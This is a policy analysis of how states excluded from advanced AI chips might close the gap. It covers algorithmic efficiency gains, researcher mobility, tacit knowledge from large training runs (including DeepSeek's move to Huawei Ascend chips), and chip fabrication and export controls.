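An agent that fails on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that fails on 0.5% has the same chance at about 138 steps. The difference in error rates is only half a percentage point and will shrink towards zero as both agents improve, but an agent with half the error rate can still complete tasks about twice as long. A user who checks the agent's work every few steps would hardly notice the difference, but one who wants to leave it alone for a week would.

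Fogelson and colleagues apply this to chip controls. Controls can maintain a lasting gap if performance has no limit. If it has one, they only delay a rival whose effective compute keeps growing exponentially, though the delay may be long because the gap usually widens before it closes.

### How fast training is getting cheaper

The follower in the example would wait 4.2 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and two years if it improved tenfold a year. Both rates are within the range of current estimates for gains from algorithms and data, excluding hardware.

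The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models and found that shared progress cut the requirement 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Ho, who worked on the threefold estimate, now guesses that the rate is about tenfold including training after the initial phase, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

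The range is wide because researchers have to infer the rate from a small number of published models, often without knowing how much compute went into them. Simple comparisons can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute, which would be a 244-million-fold improvement if extended over a year. More careful statistical estimates also have problems. The threefold estimate assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the rate as much as nine times lower.

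Even the low estimates create a problem for an international agreement that limits training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that regulators would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved, and that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tests whether a new method helps every developer equally, as a single yearly rate of improvement implies. Earlier research had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, including changes to the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and to how a model keeps track of word order. Together, these innovations made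 training only 7.9 times more efficient. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens still left the total gain below 100-fold.

Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared designs at different sizes. The Transformer replaced an older design called the LSTM. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM took about eight times as much compute as the Transformer, but to reach a higher level it took 29 times as much. This is what happens when two designs improve with compute at different rates. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as $A\,C^{-\alpha}$ for the old design and as $B\,C^{-\beta}$ for the new one, with $\beta > \alpha$. To match a new model trained with compute $C$, a developer using the old design needs $k$ times as much, where

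$$k(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\beta/\alpha-1}$$

The exponent of $C$ is positive, so the saving grows with the size of the training run.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, which they took as typical for training a notable model in 2023. At that size, the move to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold saving. The "Chinchilla" rule, a better balance between model size and amount of data, accounts for another 3.7-fold. With smaller improvements included, the total is about 3,360-fold. At $10^{16}$ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain the researchers attribute to hardware over the same length of time.

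A small developer can read the same paper as a large one and get much less out of it. It may also miss the best ideas, because a method that helps only large models shows little benefit in a small test. A state with few chips is therefore at a disadvantage in discovering new methods as well as in using them.

"Small" here means extremely small, however. An H100 at full speed can do $10^{16}$ operations in about ten seconds. Training DeepSeek-V3 took around $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations, 250 times the budget at which the 3,360-fold saving applies, so a company like DeepSeek can benefit fully from the scale-dependent gains of the past decade. China would have more difficulty with a future method that works only on clusters larger than any it can build.

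The extrapolation is also long, since the LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ operations and the result depends on a trend continuing across about five more factors of ten. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for scale-dependent progress in data on published models and judged it negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large models, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because their companies were building larger clusters. If so, researchers with few chips might find methods that suit small clusters, because few people have looked for them.

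The largest savings in Mertens and colleagues' data are far below the frontier, which seems to contradict the finding. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold in about two years. But the model that reached this score with the least compute was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and distilling the original into the smaller version. The 50-fold figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A small developer can make the same saving only if somebody else has already trained a large model and made it available.

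Better data also helps small developers. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of seven model designs and seven public data sets from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ operations, the newest data cut the compute requirement 12-fold compared with the oldest, while the newest design cut it only 3.7-fold. The data sets are free to download, so this improvement spreads as easily as a paper does. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from both good and poor text. They add that many design changes, including mixture-of-experts, were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible.

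### What laboratories still publish

The leading American companies used to publish most of what competitors needed to follow them. In 2019 OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this information. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their largest models. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only four. In 2020 the number of models with withheld code was about equal to the number with open-source code.

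Chinese companies also tend to keep their training data and code to themselves, but they still publish detailed technical reports with many of their open-weight models. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active weight per token, so anyone can work out the training compute:

$$6 \times 37\times10^{9} \times 14.8\times10^{12} \approx 3.3\times10^{24}$$

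Nobody outside OpenAI can do this reliably for GPT-5. Similarly, Mertens and colleagues took the token count for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from its release paper but had to use an outside website's estimates for large closed models. Chinese researchers also publish data sets, including Ultra-FineWeb, the newest one in Patel and Han's experiment. Stanford HAI finds that China leads the world in AI publications and citations, and that the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

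This openness helps other excluded states, which can learn from Chinese reports the methods that American companies no longer publish. It also helps the American companies, which can combine the published methods with their own secret ones. But these reports come from the same few firms that publish weights, and Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed shows that those firms may not always be so open.

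Secret methods seem to matter less at the frontier than compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to the compute used to train them. Below the frontier, the least efficient developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as the most efficient to reach the same score. Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. These figures probably reflect more than secret methods, because efficiency also varied about 40-fold between models from the same company. The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, so they miss the period in which reinforcement learning became central.

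Secrecy would matter more if AI systems took over much of the work of inventing new methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated a developer whose models improve its own research while its stock of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounted for more of the spread in outcomes than all the other inputs combined. The simulation leaves out researchers' need for compute to do training runs and experiments, which could slow progress. If progress did accelerate, though, the leader would be using methods that no outsider had read about, and the assumption that everyone shares in algorithmic progress would no longer hold.

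## Mobile researchers and engineering knowledge that is not written down

Papers and released weights leave out much of what a developer's staff know, such as which promising ideas failed, or how to tell a faulty chip from a flaw in the training data. This knowledge spreads between countries mainly when the people who have it move. A state that wants to train its own frontier models has to attract experienced people, keep those it has, or let its engineers learn by trial and error on whatever chips it can get.

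### Where leading researchers train and work

The best-known surveys of AI talent sample researchers who publish at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and treat the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes two rounds of such a survey by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. In 2019, 29% of the researchers sampled came from China, more than from any other country, but 11% of the sample worked there and 59% worked in the United States. By 2022, nearly half came from China, 28% worked there, and 42% worked in the United States.

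American institutions relied more on Chinese graduates over those three years, even though a smaller share of those graduates worked in the United States. The share of researchers at American institutions with a first degree from China rose from 27% in 2019 to 38% in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. American institutions employed 42% of all the leading authors in 2022, so about 16% of leading authors were Chinese graduates working in the United States. That is roughly a third of the authors who came from China, down from 56% in 2019.

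Most researchers from China who had already moved to the United States stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 in the 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten worked in China and three elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 were at companies and 40 were professors. The ten in China include Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot now publishes the best open-weight model, so a count of ten probably understates what China gained. The survey also doesn't cover engineers who never publish, and they hold much of the unwritten knowledge.

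The United States is gaining fewer AI researchers from abroad than it did in 2022. Stanford HAI tracks AI authors and inventors in 21 countries and reports net movement, arrivals minus departures, as a 12-month rolling average. The US figure fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, which was still the largest net inflow of any country in the data. Britain was second at 5.2. These are probably monthly averages. If so, even the 2022 peak added less than 2% a year to the roughly 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the country. The drop will therefore take years to have much effect on the size of the American AI workforce. The data leave out China, so they can't show how many researchers stayed in China or moved there instead of coming to the United States.

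### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek's papers list their authors, which gives a rare view of the staff of a leading laboratory in an excluded state. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used a public research catalogue to reconstruct the careers of the people named on the company's first five papers. Their June 2026 update, published through the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, extended the analysis to two more papers.

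| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations, ever | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation, ever | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors who signed every paper | 31 | 31 |

China can evidently staff a leading laboratory largely from its own universities and institutes. More than half of the authors with known careers had never studied or worked outside China. Of the 49 with American ties in the first study, 31 had spent only a year in the United States. Fifty-three of the authors had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates.

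The company's core, the 31 people who signed all seven papers, has more experience abroad than the rest. Only ten of them, about a third, have purely Chinese records, although the catalogue may lack records for some of the other 21. The authors with American ties are the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each. Training in the United States may have helped them, or American universities may have admitted people who were already the strongest.

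Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States has a retention problem, because most of DeepSeek's American-trained authors ended up in China. Their data can't establish that, since a Chinese researcher who stayed at Google wouldn't appear on a DeepSeek paper, and the sample therefore consists mostly of people who went back. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in the United States and found that nearly nine in ten stayed.

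Some of the career records also look wrong. The first study lists a Boston children's hospital and the drug company Otsuka as current employers of DeepSeek authors, which suggests that the catalogue sometimes confused people with the same name. Such mistakes would tend to add foreign affiliations, so the share of authors trained entirely in China may be higher than 54%.

### Barriers to arriving and leaving

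The United States has made entry harder since 2018, when it began restricting visas for some Chinese students. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing visas, border officers who searched researchers' phones and laptops, and espionage cases that often failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt racially profiled by the government. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B visas, the usual route for hiring skilled workers from abroad. The requirement lasts twelve months unless extended. Few university departments can afford the payment, unlike companies that pay their best researchers millions.

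Since early 2026, China has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg reporting. In September, officials began telling some executives at AI and chip companies that their spouses and children also need permission to go abroad, even for a short trip. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that one motive is the fear that Western companies are poaching China's best engineers.

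Wider rules took effect on 15 September. They let the government stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology import or export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to the Associated Press's *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026). People who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return.

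These limits keep experienced staff in China but may drive away beginners. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that people with international ambitions may now have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. People who leave early take less unwritten knowledge with them. The permit requirement applies to travel to any country, so Chinese engineers also find it harder to help other excluded states.

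### What blueprints leave out

The classic study of tacit knowledge is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, which draws on interviews with designers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs that only approximated a nuclear explosion, so they had to judge when to trust the results. They developed this judgement by designing weapons, seeing how the tests turned out and working beside older colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill could be lost as the designers died. A later generation would then have to reinvent much of it, even if it had the documents.

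The early spread of the atomic bomb fits this account. The United States needed about three years to build one, from 1942 to 1945. The Soviet Union took four, from 1945 to 1949, even though the spy Klaus Fuchs had given it a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Britain took five, from 1947 to 1952, with the help of scientists who had worked on the American project. Both countries knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known. The comparison is imperfect because producing plutonium took up much of the time and the later programmes had less money. Both countries eventually succeeded, so the lack of tacit knowledge only delayed them.

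In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that imitation is harder now than it was before the First World War. Germany built battleships to match Britain's new *Dreadnought* within a few years, because its steel and engineering industries already had most of the necessary skills. A stealth fighter has far more parts, and they affect one another in ways that designers discover only through testing. Knowledge of how to fix the resulting problems is spread across large organisations, not contained in any single document or person. An imitator therefore needs its own laboratories, test facilities and experienced engineers to use a stolen blueprint. Gilli and Gilli point to China's J-20 fighter, which entered service twelve years after the American F-22 and still had weaker engines, despite extensive Chinese cyber espionage.

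Their argument doesn't apply to finished AI models, because someone who steals a model's weights has the product itself, whereas someone who steals a fighter's blueprint still has to build the aircraft. It does apply to the system that trains the models, which combines tens of thousands of chips, the network between them and several layers of software. But AI engineers can learn faster than aircraft designers, because they can change a line of code and see the effect on a small model within hours. Some problems, however, appear only on a large cluster.

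### What engineers learn from large training runs

Skill at running a cluster can be expressed as a multiplier on its chips. A run that needs $C$ operations on $N$ chips, each with a peak speed of $F$ operations per second, takes

$$T = \frac{C}{N F u a}$$

seconds. Here $u$ is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach while they are working, and $a$ is the share of the time in which the run makes progress. A team that doubles $u$ or $a$ gains as much as one that doubles its number of chips.

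Meta documented both in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a report on a run that is now old but unusually well described. Over 54 days, its 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips suffered 419 unexpected interruptions, or one about every three hours, a record that *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) uses to show what failures cost in AI training. One interruption every three hours across so many chips is only one per chip every 5.8 years, or 50,700 hours. If other clusters are equally reliable, a run on $N$ chips will stop about every

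$$\frac{50{,}700}{N} \text{ hours}$$

which is half an hour for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

Engineers limit the damage by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that they can restart from. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* gives the required interval between checkpoints as 9.3 minutes for 16,000 chips and 1.5 minutes for 100,000. Saving too often wastes time, but longer gaps mean more work to repeat after a failure.

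Some faults don't stop the run. A damaged chip may return wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta found it in about one machine in a thousand, and a large run can have a case every week or two. The first sign may be an odd movement in the model's loss, which could equally come from bad data or a poor choice of settings. Someone has to decide whether to continue, go back to an earlier checkpoint or start replacing hardware, while thousands of chips sit idle. Other effects are harmless but puzzling until someone explains them. For example, Meta's run slowed by 1 to 2% in the middle of the day because the chips ran slower in the heat.

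Once engineers understand a fault, they can often write software to deal with it. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly by hand only three times in the 54 days, and the run made progress more than 90% of the time. A company can copy such software far more easily than it can hire the people who learned what the software should do. But outsiders get the software only if the company that wrote it publishes it, and it may not work on their hardware.

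Choosing the data also takes judgement. About half of Llama 3's training text was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in many languages. Meta chose these proportions by training small models on different mixtures and predicting how a large model would do on each. Another developer can easily copy the proportions, but it can't copy the result without Meta's data, because its own mathematics data may be worse or may repeat what is in the rest of its training text. Preparing data takes many people. DeepSeek's paper on V3 credited 30 people with data annotation, according to Zegart and Johnston.

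A third kind of skill is writing kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular chip. A kernel can produce correct results and still leave most of the chip idle because data arrives too late or in the wrong order. New model designs need new kernels, and even the chip's maker may not have good ones ready. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Nvidia's inference software did not run it well. Engineers at SemiAnalysis fixed part of the code, and Nvidia adopted the fix.

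### From Nvidia chips to Huawei chips

Much of this knowledge is specific to one company's hardware. Nvidia and its customers have been improving CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia chips, since 2007. Huawei's Ascend chips use different software, called CANN, which has far fewer users. When export controls push a Chinese laboratory from Nvidia to Huawei, its engineers keep their general understanding of training but have to relearn many of the details.

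DeepSeek's first known attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. According to press reports from August 2025, summarised by Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek did not complete a single successful training run for its planned R2 model, even with Huawei engineers on site. Performance was unstable, the links between chips were slow and CANN lacked functions that DeepSeek needed. The company went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference. Huawei had already trained a large model of its own, Pangu Ultra, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, but that experience was evidently not enough to make another company's model train on the same family of hardware.

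DeepSeek then moved to Huawei hardware gradually, starting with inference, which is easier than training because many copies of a finished model can run side by side and one failure does not stop the others. In September 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp with some kernels in TileLang as well as CUDA, Tom's Hardware reported. TileLang is a programming language whose compiler can translate the same kernel for different makes of chip, so engineers do not have to rewrite all of it by hand. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei announced that its whole line of Ascend SuperNode systems could run it. The South China Morning Post noted that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

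The next step was post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. A team led by Huawei post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model on Ascend 910C chips, although Tom's Hardware points out that the team gave no benchmark results. Much of this work resembles inference, because the model spends most of its time generating answers for a program to grade. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with the more complex parts of training.

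On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published Ascend versions of much of its low-level software, including its libraries for matrix multiplication, the attention step of a language model and communication between chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that neither company could have done this alone. Huawei had the chips and basic software but lacked a frontier laboratory to prove that they could train and run leading models, while DeepSeek had the models and engineers but could not buy the compute it needed.

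Two months later DeepSeek also released the inference code its live service uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chu (2026) presents the release as a way to share what DeepSeek learned from running its live service with companies that used to spend a long time adapting their software to Chinese chips.

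These releases put part of what DeepSeek's engineers learned into files that any company with Ascend chips can download, including companies in other excluded states. That should save later users much of the work that DeepSeek and Huawei did between 2025 and 2026, at least for inference. Users will still have to adapt the code if their models differ much from DeepSeek's.

Training a large model from scratch on Chinese chips is harder, but Meituan, a food-delivery company, did it in 2026. It used more than 50,000 of them to train LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, infers from the chips' small memory that they were probably Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar. If the chips failed as often as Meta's H100s, the run would have stopped about once an hour. Meituan reported that it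 never had to go back to an earlier state of the model.

Meituan's engineers planned around the weaknesses of the hardware. They divided the work among the chips in six ways, moved some of it from calculation to memory, and grouped up to 48 machines into "superpods" with fast internal links, which raised throughput by about 30%. LongCat-2.0 performs well below the leading models, at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Cunningham finds Meituan's account technically plausible but notes that it omits the run's length, utilisation and failure rate, which are needed to judge how skilfully the team ran the cluster.

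Cunningham's estimates show how much training time depends on that skill. Training a model the size of Kimi K3 on 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips would take between 33 and 146 days, depending on utilisation and the time lost to failures.

By Meta's figures, Llama 3's training run reached a utilisation of around 40% and made progress for at least 90% of the time, so $u \times a$ was about 0.36. For LongCat, Cunningham assumes a utilisation of 30%, the figure Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra, and progress for 40 to 75% of the time. That gives 0.12 to 0.23, so a Chinese cluster would need 1.6 to 3 times as much rated computing power to finish the same run in the same time. Slow links between chips cause some of this loss, and better engineering can only partly make up for them.

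The companies with the most to lose from a failed run are still cautious. Cunningham writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use Ascend 950 chips as its main hardware for training V5 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If it succeeds, it will have gone from a failed run to a flagship model on Huawei chips in about two years. Meituan announced LongCat-2.0, a less capable model designed for its chips, ten months after the reports of DeepSeek's failure. One to two years is a reasonable estimate of the delay for China, which has thousands of experienced engineers and a chip designer willing to send its staff to a customer. A country without either would probably take longer, unless DeepSeek's published software covers most of what it needs.

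### Evidence that know-how spreads quickly

Elon Musk's company xAI is the usual example of a newcomer that caught up fast. Musk announced it in July 2023, and 19 months later, in February 2025, it released Grok 3, which was competitive with the best models of the time. xAI did not have to build up its engineering knowledge from scratch, because its founding team came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and other leading organisations. It could also buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford. Its example shows how quickly experienced people can repeat their work for a new employer in a country where they can get the same hardware. An excluded state would find it hard to get either the people or the hardware.

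Small teams can also easily reproduce older models. OpenAI, a leading laboratory, built GPT-2 in 2019. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy reproduced it in 24 hours on eight H100s for $672, and published the code. Karpathy had helped to found OpenAI, but people who run his code need little of that experience. The low price is another example of the access effect.

But a reproduction this small avoids most of the problems of a large run. At the failure rate of Meta's cluster, eight chips running for a day (192 chip-hours) would have about a 0.4% chance of an interruption. Someone who trains GPT-2 this way learns how a language model works but almost nothing about keeping 50,000 chips running. The know-how for training a model of any given size seems to become public within a few years, while the largest runs keep presenting new problems.

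AI models may be the best substitute for missing experience. They already write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and they are most useful when a computer can check the result. For example, a program can test within seconds whether a new kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and test programs, made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind said that this kind of work had taken experts weeks and now took days.

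The same approach should help engineers move software from CUDA to CANN. Models have been trained on far less code for Ascend than for Nvidia chips, but they can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work. An excluded state can do this with an open-weight model, which it can download regardless of travel bans or visa rules, though the model will be some months behind the leaders' best.

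This kind of trial and error works less well for problems that appear only in large runs, because each attempt may occupy thousands of chips. A model also can't learn from records it hasn't been given, and the best records of how large clusters fail belong to the companies that operate them. Those companies can train their internal models on these records, and every new engineer they hire could then learn from the models.

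Automated trial and error also uses a lot of compute. The more a laboratory relies on AI models to rediscover what experienced engineers know, the more chips it needs to run the models and test the approaches they generate. AI assistance could therefore ease a shortage of experts while worsening a shortage of chips.

### Whether hiring individuals is enough

One person can carry an important idea across a border. Learning that a certain method works, or that a competitor gave up on another, can save a laboratory months of experiments. But running a frontier project takes many kinds of skill at once. The DeepSeek-V3 paper had 197 authors, of whom Zegart and Johnston count 148 in research and engineering. The 31 people who signed every paper in their study had worked together through several generations of models. A competitor that hired three of them would not acquire what the group had learned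 about working as a team.

A researcher can achieve much more where capable colleagues are already available. When Yang founded Moonshot, China had plenty of engineers to recruit and companies that had trained large models. A country with few AI researchers could hire someone equally good and get much less in return, because it would also have to find specialists in networking, data and kernels. Even a sizeable group of experienced scientists may not make up for a lack of facilities. Britain had about two dozen scientists on the American atomic bomb project and still needed five years to repeat the work at home.

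The most direct way to move a whole team is to buy its company. Meta tried to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that makes AI agents, for about $2 billion. Beijing blocked the deal in April 2026, apparently because it was worried about losing advanced technology. Chinese officials now treat the sale of a start-up as the same kind of problem as the departure of an engineer.

An excluded state can adapt an open-weight model and run it for local users with a few good engineers and published software. To train a model near the frontier, it needs a team of a hundred or more people and a large cluster for them to practise on. Without the cluster, it will also struggle to keep the team. Sheehan and Zhuang note that ambitious Chinese researchers once had to go abroad to work at the forefront of AI and no longer do, because Chinese companies now train frontier models themselves. A laboratory that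 can't get enough chips will find it harder to offer such work.

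## Chip fabrication

China has enough engineers to train large models but not enough chips. Only a few companies can make leading-edge processors or memory for AI chips, and China is trying to reproduce almost every step of the process at home. No other excluded state is attempting nearly as much.

### From silicon wafer to AI chip

Chipmakers start with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and print many copies of the same circuit on it. Each copy is a die. For every layer of the circuit, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer or deposit new material on it, and the cycle repeats dozens of times.

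Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The most advanced lithography machines, which only ASML makes, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and cost around $250 million each. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes how they work. Lasers hit drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn them into 200,000 °C plasma, which gives off EUV light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019.

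Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of them, immersion machines, have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. They can print 28 nm-class circuits in a single exposure. (These labels name generations of technology and no longer match any measurement on the chip.) Chipmakers can reach the 7 nm class by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. This technique, called multipatterning, makes production slower, more expensive and more prone to error.

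TSMC makes its most advanced processors with EUV. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has to use DUV. Epoch AI puts the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips at 224 million transistors per square millimetre, and SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030, because both companies are moving to denser processes. A company needs more than the right machines to compete with TSMC. Samsung and Intel also have EUV machines, yet TSMC still makes nearly all the world's AI processors.

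High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive part of an AI chip, is made in different factories from the processor. Its makers stack eight or more thin dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and connect them with vertical wires. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the market.

The Chinese company CXMT shows how long it takes to join the established DRAM makers. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces its start in 2016 to an entrepreneur and the city government of Hefei. CXMT licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and obtained 2.8 terabytes of its technical documents. It also hired a senior Qimonda engineer who could tell the staff which designs to keep and how to get from a laboratory sample to mass production. Even with this head start, CXMT made its first annual profit only in 2025,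 after accumulating losses of 36.65 billion yuan (about $5 billion). Few private investors would have waited so long, but Hefei's state funds, which had paid for about 80% of the first phase, kept a stake throughout.

In the last step, packaging, a factory places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin piece of silicon full of tiny wires. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, and according to Epoch AI, a shortage of it was the main limit on the world's AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but Epoch AI estimates that they used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor wafers. AI companies could therefore outbid phone makers for more wafers, but they already had nearly all the high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS capacity.

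### Why large dies are hard to make

Some dies on every wafer don't work, because a speck of dust or a flaw in the printing has ruined them. The share that does work is the yield. If defects fall at random and a single one ruins a die, the yield is

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where $D$ is the number of defects per square centimetre and $A$ is the area of the die. Yield falls exponentially with area, so a large die suffers much more from an immature process than a small one does.

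Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, has two processor dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². Suppose, for illustration, that there are 0.3 defects per square centimetre.

| | 665 mm² die (910C) | 400 mm² die (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 14% | 30% |
| Dies per wafer, ignoring waste at the edge | 106 | 177 |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 53 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 7 | 26 |

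Making the die 40% smaller would give Huawei nearly four times as many working chips from each wafer, and over twice as much working silicon by area. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the change to improve yield. Many of the dies in the 910C came from TSMC, which made them for a Huawei proxy, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise describes smaller dies and advanced packaging as a way for Huawei to offset SMIC's older technology.

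SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate, and designers can save some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part. Actual yields may therefore be quite different, but the direction of the effect is clear.

### Controls on tools and memory

In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, and ASML told Reuters that it has never sold one there. In 2022 the United States widened the controls to many other chipmaking tools, and the restrictions now cover some DUV machines. In December 2024 the United States also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

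These controls have had large gaps. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American rules six months late or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese factories order years' worth of equipment. As of September 2025, ASML could still sell China the NXT:1980, a DUV machine good enough for 7 nm-class chips. The memory rule was not fully enforced until about a month after it was announced. Samsung used that month to ship seven million HBM stacks to China, more than half of the 13 million that the country stockpiled.

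China still makes AI chips despite the export controls, but the controls have kept SMIC on an older process and forced Huawei to rely on a stockpile of foreign memory that is now running out.

### How much Huawei and Nvidia produce

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many chips Huawei would make that year. Every chip needs memory, so Epoch worked out how much memory Huawei could get from each source and which Huawei chips it would fit.

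| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Each Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, so Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s come to about 540,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The older but larger 910Cs bring Huawei's total to 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

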